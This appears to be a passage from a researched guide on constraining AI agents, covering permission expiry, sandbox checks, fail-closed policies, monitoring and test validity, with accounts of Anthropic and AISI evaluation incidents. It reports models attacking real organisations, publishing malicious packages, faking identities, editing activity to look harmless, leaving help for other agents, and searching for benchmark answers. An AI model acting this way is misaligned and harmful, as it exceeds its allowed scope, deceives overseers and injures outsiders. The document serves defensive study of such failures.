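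These precautions do not reproduce all the conditions of the next step. Some fraudsters, for example, will turn up only once the agent can pay large refunds by itself. It is therefore safer to treat a clean record as a reason to try the next step than as a measure of the failure rate there, and to start a new count once the permission is widened.

### Approval by a person

The best evidence on how well human approval works as an intermediate step comes from coding agents. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users had stopped reading them. To find out whether they had, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling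 them what it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced one request with the text of a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated review blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so a person and the automated review together would have caught 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. These limitations probably don't reverse the result, because the gap between the testers and the automated review is so wide.

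Inattentive reviewers also weaken the evidence from the draft step. If reviewers catch a fraction *c* of bad drafts and reject none of *n* drafts, the upper bound on the rate of bad drafts is about 3/(*c* × *n*). For 300 drafts, that bound is 1% if reviewers catch every bad draft, but about 7.4% if they catch only 13.6% of them. The company can measure *c* by secretly including bad drafts of its own that the payment service will not pay.

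Reviewers may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of individual requests. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a plan can be wrong in ways unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people do read plans. Claude Code's sandbox also helped by cutting the number of requests by 84%.

Automated review can take over many of the remaining decisions, though it makes mistakes too. Anthropic reported that its classifier caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user would have wanted, for example by using a credential it found. That figure comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 91%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user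 had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested automated review. On tasks designed to leave the agent's authority unclear, automated review reportedly missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. The wide range of results suggests that it is much better at spotting an obviously dangerous command than at judging what a vague instruction permits.

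By November 2026, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan started in automated review mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The refund company could similarly have a classifier check refunds under $100 and a person check the few large ones. The caps should stay in place for both.

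### Permissions that expire

People who tire of approving requests may grant a permanent permission instead. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed practically any command. Such a rule stays in force long after the task that prompted it, though automated review now suspends the broadest rules for as long as it is switched on.

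A safer method is to grant a permission for one part of a task and withdraw it when that part is finished. Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO system does this for coding agents. Before a task starts, someone writes a contract listing the files and tools the agent starts with, the extra ones it may request, and the events that end each extra permission. If the contract allows a request for a file, PORTICO issues a temporary pass for that file and the requested kind of action. Once the relevant tests succeed, PORTICO cancels the pass and rejects any later attempt to use it. PORTICO runs those tests itself, so the agent cannot keep or regain a permission just by making claims about its progress.

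Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO blocked it in all ten runs, while the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, the agent used a permission once and then received a planted instruction to use it again to change a file, alter a project's version history or contact an outside address. PORTICO blocked all six harmful actions, and the version that never withdrew permissions allowed them all.

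These experiments deliberately set up attempts to reuse old permissions, so they show that expiry works but not how often agents would misuse one in practice. The results also depend on the contract, because PORTICO will enforce it even if it grants too much.

Agents complete fewer tasks when their permissions expire. On a set of coding tasks that often required extra files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed allowlist. When they could not request extra files, they completed about a fifth. In another set, they completed 31 of 42 runs under PORTICO and all 42 when permissions never expired. Some permissions expired too early, and some agents didn't request new ones. During development, a failed run is usually less harmful than a forgotten permission, and developers can use each failure to find where the contract is too strict.

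*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes a simpler approach, which chooses an agent's tools at the start of each session. OpenClaw gives an agent at least 15 tools by default, even if it only has to summarise a document. The paper's system, AgentWarden, predicts the type of task from the user's first message and offers only the tools that this type normally needs. For a summary, it offers four tools, which is 73% fewer. If the prediction is too uncertain, AgentWarden gives the agent a read-only set of tools.

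Sidik and Rokach also trained a policy to learn from past sessions which tools each type of task required. In production testing, it offered a single memory-search tool for every type, so the system had to fall back on handwritten rules. In a standard test with 949 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent read, AgentWarden lowered the attackers' success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Removing unnecessary tools offers little protection when an attack can succeed with the tools that remain. For instance, hidden instructions can still cause an agent that needs to send email to send the wrong message.

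AgentWarden's design is based on the idea that an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't know about. Santos-Grueiro's results on this are mixed. In one set of runs, agents that could see all the actions made 84 forbidden attempts, compared with 67 by agents that saw only the permitted ones. In a smaller check, the agents that saw everything made fewer forbidden attempts, 39 compared with 48. PORTICO's rules blocked all of these attempts, so a developer should rely mainly on enforcement and treat hiding tools as an extra.

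The refund agent's permission to pay could begin when a customer's case opens and expire when the case closes or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. Even if the agent ignored the case and issued refunds as fast as its original rate limit allowed, it could issue only 30 in that time. The agent's promotion to its current stage should expire too. A company might require a new set of clean runs every three months and automatically withdraw the wider permission if nobody has renewed it.

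## Checking that the limits are in force before and during a run

A limit, such as an expiry date on a permission, is useless if the program that should enforce it is misconfigured. In seven test runs in 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations over an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew was open.

### Four incidents at one testing partner

The seven runs make up four incidents. Anthropic disclosed three on July 30 and the fourth in early September. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that one company, Irregular, built. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

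In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. It did not tell them which systems they were allowed to attack or where they could look for the flag. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What happened to the exercise | Harm to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | It downloaded user data and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
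| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to plant software that the fictional company would install | It published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into an outside system, downloaded files and left a remote-control script | It recognised a real company and stopped |
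| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | It took credentials, changed a system's settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which it thought had mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Irregular told Axios in July that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

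### How Anthropic found the incidents

No alarm alerted Anthropic to any of the incidents. It began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it contacted Irregular and the affected organisations. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

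The search relied on AI agents and covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. It missed a set of runs that had also been connected to the internet. Anthropic's staff found these in August while assembling records for METR to review, and discovered among them the fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

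The search found the known cases again, which is reassuring, but its designers already knew what those cases looked like. A harder test would be to hide invented cases of other kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it found all of 60 such cases, the 3/*n* rule would give 95% confidence that it misses at most about 5% of cases like them.

### Attempting a forbidden action before the run

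Anthropic says carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The most direct check is to try something the limit should prevent. For example, if a sandbox is supposed to have no internet access, a script inside it can request a page from a server the company owns. If the page arrives, the run should not start.

A refused request is weak evidence that the sandbox's limits work unless the same request succeeds from outside the sandbox, because the server might be down. The script should use the agent's own account and tools, since an administrator's account may be under different rules. It should also try the request from every machine the agent can reach. In at least one of the incidents, the open connection was on the machines the model was supposed to attack, so a check run only from the model's starting point could have missed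 it.

The same approach works for other limits. For the refund agent, with its burst allowance of 10 refunds and its $50 maximum, the checks might include these:

| Limit | Harmless attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Fetch a page from a company server that is not on the list | The proxy refuses and logs the attempt |
| File access | Change an empty marker file outside the permitted folder | The file stays as it was |
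| Credential | Use the agent's key to open an empty table in the live database | The database refuses |
| Maximum refund | Refund $51 to the company's own test account | The payment service refuses |
| Rate limit | Request 11 one-cent refunds at once | The payment service pays ten |
| Expired permission | Request a one-cent refund on a closed test case | The payment service refuses |

Each test of a limit has to be harmless even if the limit is missing. For example, no one should check whether an agent can delete the live database by telling it to try.

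*Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide from the AI consultancy Convective, recommends writing a script that attempts actions the sandbox should block and running it after every change, because a tool update can stop a rule from applying without anyone noticing. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation.

A script covers only the escape routes its author thought of, so Anthropic also asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to get out. The partner tells the model to stop and report if it gets out. This test is riskier than running a script, so it has to be closely supervised by people and run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

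### Checking that the agent can finish the task within its limits

Three of the four incidents began after the model failed to get the flag or lost contact with its target. Agents that cannot complete a task as intended often look for another way, so Anthropic asks partners to confirm that every challenge can be solved. The best way to confirm this is to have a person or script solve the challenge using only the actions the agent is allowed.

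When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, wrong configurations and opportunities to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms.

A task can also become impossible partway through. The research model's target was set to run for only 24 hours, so it would have passed a check at the start. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke its target by accident. A program outside the sandbox should therefore keep checking that the target is working and end the run if it isn't. In both incidents, that would have stopped the model before it went looking elsewhere.

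The people who write the scenario should also check its names against real ones. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because the fictional one had nearly the same name. Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as ".test", for this kind of use, so no real website can have them.

### Stating boundaries as instructions

Anthropic now asks partners to say in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. It recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network and left it open. In that case the statement would be false, and a model that trusted the statement would have a reason to treat any website it reached as a simulation.

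Anthropic tested the effect of such wording by replaying parts of the incidents with changes to the text. In the Opus 4.7 run it studied most closely, the model kept interacting with the real company's systems in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, but treated attacking it as permitted.

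The effect of an instruction can fade quickly. In replays from points near Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model never stopped without a reminder of the task's scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. These replays began after the model had already gone wrong, so an instruction at the start of a run might work better than they suggest, but it could still fade over a run as long as Mythos 5's, which lasted almost 1,900 actions. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether, which looks optimistic given the replays. Repeating the scope during a long run takes little effort and probably helps, but the network still has to be closed.

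### Why a limit should fail closed

A limit fails closed if the agent has to stop when the limit breaks, and fails open if the agent can carry on without it. Suppose the program that adds up the refund agent's daily payments crashes. If the payment service then rejects every refund, customers have to wait for their money. If it approves every refund, the company has no daily cap and may not find out until it has lost far more than the cap would have allowed.

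GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* describes rules that administrators can set for everyone in a company who uses Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Several of these settings fail closed, meaning that Copilot stays restricted when something goes wrong. If the sandbox is mandatory and Copilot cannot enforce it on a computer, Copilot blocks the model and its tools completely. Another setting turns off bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. If an administrator misspells the setting's value, Copilot's command-line program still turns bypass mode off. Administrators can also require Copilot to download the current rules whenever it starts. With that requirement on, Copilot will not use an old copy if the download fails.

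Failing closed, which means blocking the agent when its limits can't be enforced, is often optional. If an administrator only switches on Copilot's sandbox from GitHub's servers, the agent can still run without it on a computer that does not support it. A second setting blocks the agent in that situation, and a third prevents users from switching the sandbox off for the rest of a session.

The drawback is that more things can stop the agent from working. If the rules must be downloaded and the download fails, people cannot use Copilot at all in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, until the download succeeds.

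A sudden stop can also leave work half finished. For example, an agent may have cancelled a customer's order but not yet placed the replacement. A program other than the agent should then run the compensating transactions.

### How a policy file can fail silently

A company can write a strict rule that never takes effect because of a mistake in its settings. On September 25, 2026, GitHub released a validator that checks Copilot's settings for such mistakes. Badly formed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced", according to GitHub's announcement, as quoted by Convective.

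Such mistakes are easy to overlook because the agent does its job as usual when a restriction is missing, so nobody has a reason to look at the file. Someone would investigate if the agent lacked a permission it needed, because it would fail its task.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Policies set via GPO can be bypassed/canceled by using an invalid policies.json* (emilghitta, 2020) reports that pre-release versions of Firefox dropped valid policies an administrator had set elsewhere if the program's folder contained an invalid policy file. An agent that can write to a folder like that could accidentally remove its own restrictions.

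A correctly written file can also protect less than its author expects. When a team using Copilot sets its own sandbox settings, they replace all of its company's defaults, so any restriction the team forgets to copy disappears. GitHub does not support lists of permitted websites in the file it distributes from its servers, so an administrator has to set those on each device. On Windows, the lists restrict only programs that use the proxy.

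Rule changes can take time to reach a running agent. Copilot fetches the file when a user signs in and refreshes it every hour, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026). If a company withdrew the refund agent's permission through a file like this, the agent could issue up to 10 + 2 × 60 = 130 more refunds, worth $6,500, before the change reached it. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code session left open for weeks can lag behind a change in policy. Administrators can require a minimum version of the program, which prevents older versions from starting but does not end sessions already running.

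The policy may not cover every place where an agent runs. When GitHub (2026) extended its central settings to the Copilot app and its cloud agent in July, it described any program outside a company's policy as a gap. Convective points out that the app's local sandbox does not apply to cloud sessions or remote computers. It recommends listing every place where an agent can run and marking those the policy covers.

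A validator can find a badly formed file but cannot show that a particular computer is enforcing the rules. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* tells administrators to verify the controls in the programs and environments their developers use. After each change, someone should start a new session, check which rules the agent's program has loaded, and run the script of forbidden attempts there.

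### Watching for departures from scope

Anthropic had plenty of time to intervene in the longest runs. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action but did not publish a malicious package until about its 1,400th. An alert at the first connection would have left someone well over a thousand actions in which to stop the run.

That alert does not require any judgement about what the agent is trying to do, because any successful connection from a sandbox that should have none shows that a limit has failed. A simple program can then end the run. Tests that need some internet access are harder to monitor, because someone has to decide whether each action belongs to the task. Anthropic asks partners to give the monitor a description of the exercise's scope and to have it check the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor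 should alert a person and end the exercise.

Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of the first three incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. One of its systems for reviewing runs afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the AI model it relies on accepted Mythos 5's written claims that everything was simulated. The system did much better when it was given only the actions and their results. A developer should therefore have at least one monitor that is never given the agent's explanations, such as a program that reads the network log.

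A limit on the number of actions would also have helped. If each run had ended after 1,000 actions, Mythos 5 would not have published its package. In the most closely studied Opus 4.7 run, the model found the real company after about 1,800 actions, so the limit would have ended the run before that happened. The research model began breaking into outside systems at about its 770th action, so the limit would have shortened that attack but not prevented it.

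### A tested way to stop

In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that it could no longer reach its target and tried to end the task with a command. The command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the software that ran the test. The model tried to end the task seven more times. It then broke into an outside system, and the run ended only when its token budget ran out.

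An agent is safer if it can give up. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was down. When the replay started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The developer should therefore tell the agent at the beginning how to stop, and test the stop command before every series of runs.

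People also need a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. The person on duty should be able to cut the network connection, cancel the agent's credentials and halt its programs from outside the sandbox. To test this, a colleague can start a harmless run that uses several helper agents and a queue of pending actions, then ask the person on duty to stop it. The colleague should keep timing until the last action by anything the agent started, which may come long after the stop command.

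Stopping an agent quickly does not recall what it has already released. The public registry removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but by then 15 systems had installed it.

### Reviewing records and measuring the detection delay

The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July took place in April, so the detection delay was at least 12 weeks. For the January incident, it was at least six months. The runs lasted 34 hours at most, so every one had ended long before anybody noticed a problem. When the detection delay is longer than the run, the number of harmful actions the agent can take depends only on the length of the run and the other limits.

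The delay still matters after the run has ended, because an organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot replace its stolen passwords or warn its users. In July, Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations after identifying the incidents. A developer should therefore record when it notifies any affected organisation, as well as the times of the action, the alert and the stop.

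A developer can measure the detection delay better by running drills than by waiting for a real incident. In a drill, the developer plants a harmless violation, such as a request to a forbidden company server, without warning the staff on duty, and times how long they take to respond. A few drills leave a lot of uncertainty. If staff respond within 30 minutes in all of 20 drills, up to 15% of responses could still take longer, by the 3/*n* rule.

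Anthropic had mostly reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. If a reviewer checks a random fraction *s* of all runs, the chance of missing all *m* bad ones is about (1 − *s*)ᵐ. With *s* = 10%, a reviewer would have a 48% chance of missing all seven runs in these incidents, and a 90% chance of missing any given one. Automated review makes it practical to check every run, and people can then read the ones it flags.

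Reviewers also need a complete list of runs. Anthropic first searched only the runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, which left out others where access was possible. A log from the network equipment would have shown which test machines had connected to the internet, even if staff were wrong about how they had configured them.

### Anthropic's changes in August 2026

Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. After the incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

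During the pauses, Anthropic built its classifier that blocks actions before they run. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, and it also ends the task when it flags an action. Anthropic made a separate version for training, because a model might learn to avoid a monitor if it loses rewards whenever the monitor catches it. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and began building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

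Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices on isolation, solvable tasks, scope and live monitoring. By default, the only connection out of the sandbox should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the testing organisation must first check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. By August 31, Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cybersecurity tests under these rules. Most training had also resumed, though some high-risk environments still awaited human review.

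There is little evidence about how well the changes work. Anthropic has tested its new monitors on the old incidents, which shows that they could have caught behaviour of that kind but not how often they would miss something new. It also searched its recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to harm outside the sandbox. Anthropic has not published the number of out-of-scope runs before and after the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rate has fallen.

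The new rules were also written for cybersecurity tests. The false murder tip came from an ordinary task on a live website, and Anthropic discovered it four weeks after announcing the changes. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

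## Testing whether a restricted agent still gives valid results

Isolating a test from the internet protects outsiders, but it can change what the test measures. Test validity is how well a test result supports the claim someone draws from it, so it depends on the claim as well as the test.

### Three claims a test may support

A company testing the refund agent might want to know whether the agent could get around the $50 refund limit, whether it would try, and what share of ordinary requests it will handle correctly. These questions are about the agent's maximum capability, its typical behavior, and its performance in use. Restricting the agent can make a test overestimate or underestimate any of the three.

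| Claim | Why the result may look too low or too harmful | Why the result may look too good |
|---|---|---|
| The most the agent can do | It ran out of time or lacked a tool | It found the answer instead of working it out |
| How it tends to behave | The limit made the task impossible, or the setting seemed fake | It had no opportunity to do harm, or it suspected a test |
| How well it will do in use | It lacked something it will have in use | The sandbox left out real difficulties, such as fraud |

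*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that an agent that completes a task has shown it can do so, which means a test sets a lower bound on the most the agent can do. Failure under tight limits is much weaker evidence that the agent can't do the task, since it might have succeeded with more time or another tool.

Although limits can spoil a test, they can also improve it by preventing cheating, which AISI warns can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that during BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 searched the web for the test's answers and tried to decrypt its data. Blocking the websites that hold the answers would make such a score more trustworthy.

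Limits can easily hide how an agent tends to behave. When AISI simulated attacks on outsiders, Claude Mythos 5 did not always complete the attack. The main reasons it gave in its written reasoning were practical obstacles, such as being unable to send email or open an account. Testers should therefore count the attempts and record why each one stopped.

A test of how an agent will perform in use should apply the same limits the agent will have then. If the refund agent will work under a $100 cap, a test without the cap would be misleading. A problem arises when the developer plans to loosen a limit after the test.

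### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI gave agents open internet access in July 2026 while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent practises attacks, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI wanted to measure the most the agents could do, and a capable human attacker would have internet access. It also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

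Seven models made the 122 runs, with Mythos 5 making 43 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol making 35. The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

In the most serious case, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026), Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge as intended, then found a public software project that it believed was connected to the exercise. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent researched its maintainers, proposed a malicious change to their code and created fake identities to vouch for the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI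 coding tools, to run malicious code.

The maintainers refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The way AISI set up the test partly explains the agents' unsanctioned actions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders, because it did not think models trained to behave well needed that instruction. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

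The faulty prompts also make the runs weaker evidence of what the models could do, because an agent that believes a task has no legitimate solution may stop looking for one. In another AISI test, a configuration error had made the challenge impossible, so the model's failure to solve it provided no evidence about its ability. During that test, the model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems.

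### Why ten runs might have missed it

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, were affected. If each run had an independent 21% chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance (0.79¹⁰) of seeing no affected runs.

The runs were not fully independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. An agent with a ready-made fake account has less to do before it can deceive someone, so one bad run made others more likely.

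When bad runs cluster like this, a short test is more likely to miss them. Suppose that in half of all test series no agent starts the behaviour, and in the other half it spreads until it affects 42% of runs. The average is still 21%, but ten runs from a single series would now all be clean about half the time. The 21% may also overstate how often an agent would begin such an attack by itself, depending on how many of the nine agents used what others had left behind.

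AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and decided to build detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had in all its other evaluations. The controls are meant to limit what agents can reach while keeping the realism the tests need. AISI also added checks that the intended solution works and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. By October it had made these changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

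Such controls make the tests somewhat less realistic, because an agent may need a tool from a website that nobody thought to permit. They can also make the results easier to interpret. If agents can't leave anything on a public website, they can't pass help to later runs, so each run is separate evidence again.

### Token and step budgets

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, ran models through simulated network attacks with different token budgets to measure how much a cap on tokens can lower an agent's score. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The effect may be smaller for tasks that don't involve a long chain of steps.

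A developer can check whether a spending cap is lowering an agent's score by testing the agent with several caps. In the test of 40 billing-software bugs, the company could allow $5, $10 and then $20 of model use for each bug. If the agent fixed 22, 27 and 31 bugs, its score would still be rising, and the company should report that the agent can fix at least 31. If it fixed 22, 23 and 23, a larger budget would probably make little difference.

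These three tests could cost up to 40 × $35 = $1,400. The company could instead run only the $20 test, for up to $800, and record how much the agent had spent when it fixed each bug. This would give the score for every smaller budget, but only if the agent behaves the same way whether it has $5 left or $15.

Some restricted agents don't give valid results. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept track of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. When the model estimated that it was near the end of the window, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even if it had plenty of room. To remedy this, Cognition gave the model a window of a million tokens but used only 200,000.

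That is one company's account of an older model, so developers should test their own agent. They can, for example, enforce the same cap in every run but tell the agent about it in only half of them. If the scores differ, they should choose the version that matches real use.

Budgets also affect what a test reveals about behaviour. In the most closely studied Opus 4.7 run, a 1,000-action limit would have protected the real company but also given the model a clean record. A developer who sets such a limit for safety should not treat that record as evidence of how the model behaves in longer runs.

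In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the late part of a run without generating the early part. They began each simulated challenge with a summary of earlier failed attempts, like the summaries agents write for themselves when their context window fills up. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 often ran out of context, so its measured rate of attacks may be too low. The method also assumes that a model reacts to a history it is given as it would to its own.

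### Simulated tools and recorded websites

Testers can give an agent tools that only seem to work. When the agent tries to send an email, for example, the simulated tool returns a confirmation, but no email leaves the sandbox. The agent can then attempt something harmful without hurting anyone.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes ToolEmu, an early system of this kind. It used a language model to make up each tool's response, so the testers didn't have to build the tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in the real world. This figure doesn't measure how many real failures the simulation missed.

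In 2026, AISI and Anthropic both used versions of Petri, a testing program in which one AI model, the auditor, simulates another model's environment. In these tests, the auditor simulated GitHub, making up the repositories, error messages and replies from other users. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models did so in less than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident for this reason.

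A simulation's accuracy is hard to judge by comparing its results with the real incident. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of the real runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's simulated challenges. But the simulated challenges began after a series of failures, and the two percentages cover different actions, so the gap could come from either of these differences or from the simulation itself.

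To isolate the effect of the simulation, testers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with real and simulated tools. Neither AISI nor Anthropic did this in these studies, and nobody could do it safely for attacks on outsiders. A developer can do it for harmless tasks. For instance, staff could give the refund agent the same invented cases through the payment company's own test system and through a simulated one, then compare what it did.

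Recorded websites raise similar problems. A recording returns the same saved pages in every run, which makes results easy to reproduce. But if the agent follows a link to an unsaved page, it gets an error that the live site would not have given, so it may fail a task it could have done. An agent that does well on the recording may also fail on the live site, which can interrupt it with a login page, a change of layout or a block on automated visitors.

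A recording can also look out of date. In one of Anthropic's simulations, a model cited the dates on security certificates as evidence that the websites it could see were fake. These studies did not directly compare the same agent's performance on recorded and live versions of the same site. Until a developer makes that comparison, a score on recorded sites is evidence only of how the agent performs on recorded sites. The developer could make the comparison using tasks that only involve reading, since fetching public pages is low-risk.

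### Anthropic's replication

After its own four incidents, Anthropic built a test to see how newer models would behave in a similar position. Each model received a capture-the-flag task on a realistic but simulated internet, and the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took any of several actions, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into another party's system.

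Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. With 150 runs per model, chance could account for only a few percentage points, so the newer models did behave better in this test. But several older models also behaved better than Mythos 5, with rates of 21% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 39% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was an outlier, and much of the fall from roughly 80% to 30% is a return to the earlier level.

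Anthropic doubts that the rates would carry over to real use. The auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often a real user would give an agent an impossible task with unclear authority. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it believed the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors.

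Those conclusions are correct in a simulation. A model that plants malicious code on a fake website has harmed nobody, and it may have worked out that the site was fake from messages that read as if an AI had written them. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because in July Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated and attacked them. A model's belief that its target is fake does not protect the target if the belief is wrong. Treating the behaviour as evidence of a problem is safer for a developer deciding whether to restrict an agent, though Anthropic's caution seems right for estimating how often the agent would do harm in use.

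The results also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic tested whether models would try to leave a simulated sandbox during ordinary software work, and the rates were 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. In single-step replays of the original incidents, Opus 5 always held back when it took over from Mythos 5, but almost never when it took over from the internal research model. AISI's simulated challenges gave a much lower rate for Opus 5, which tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. AISI counted a narrower set of actions, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but either one alone would give a developer a very different impression of Opus 5 from the other.

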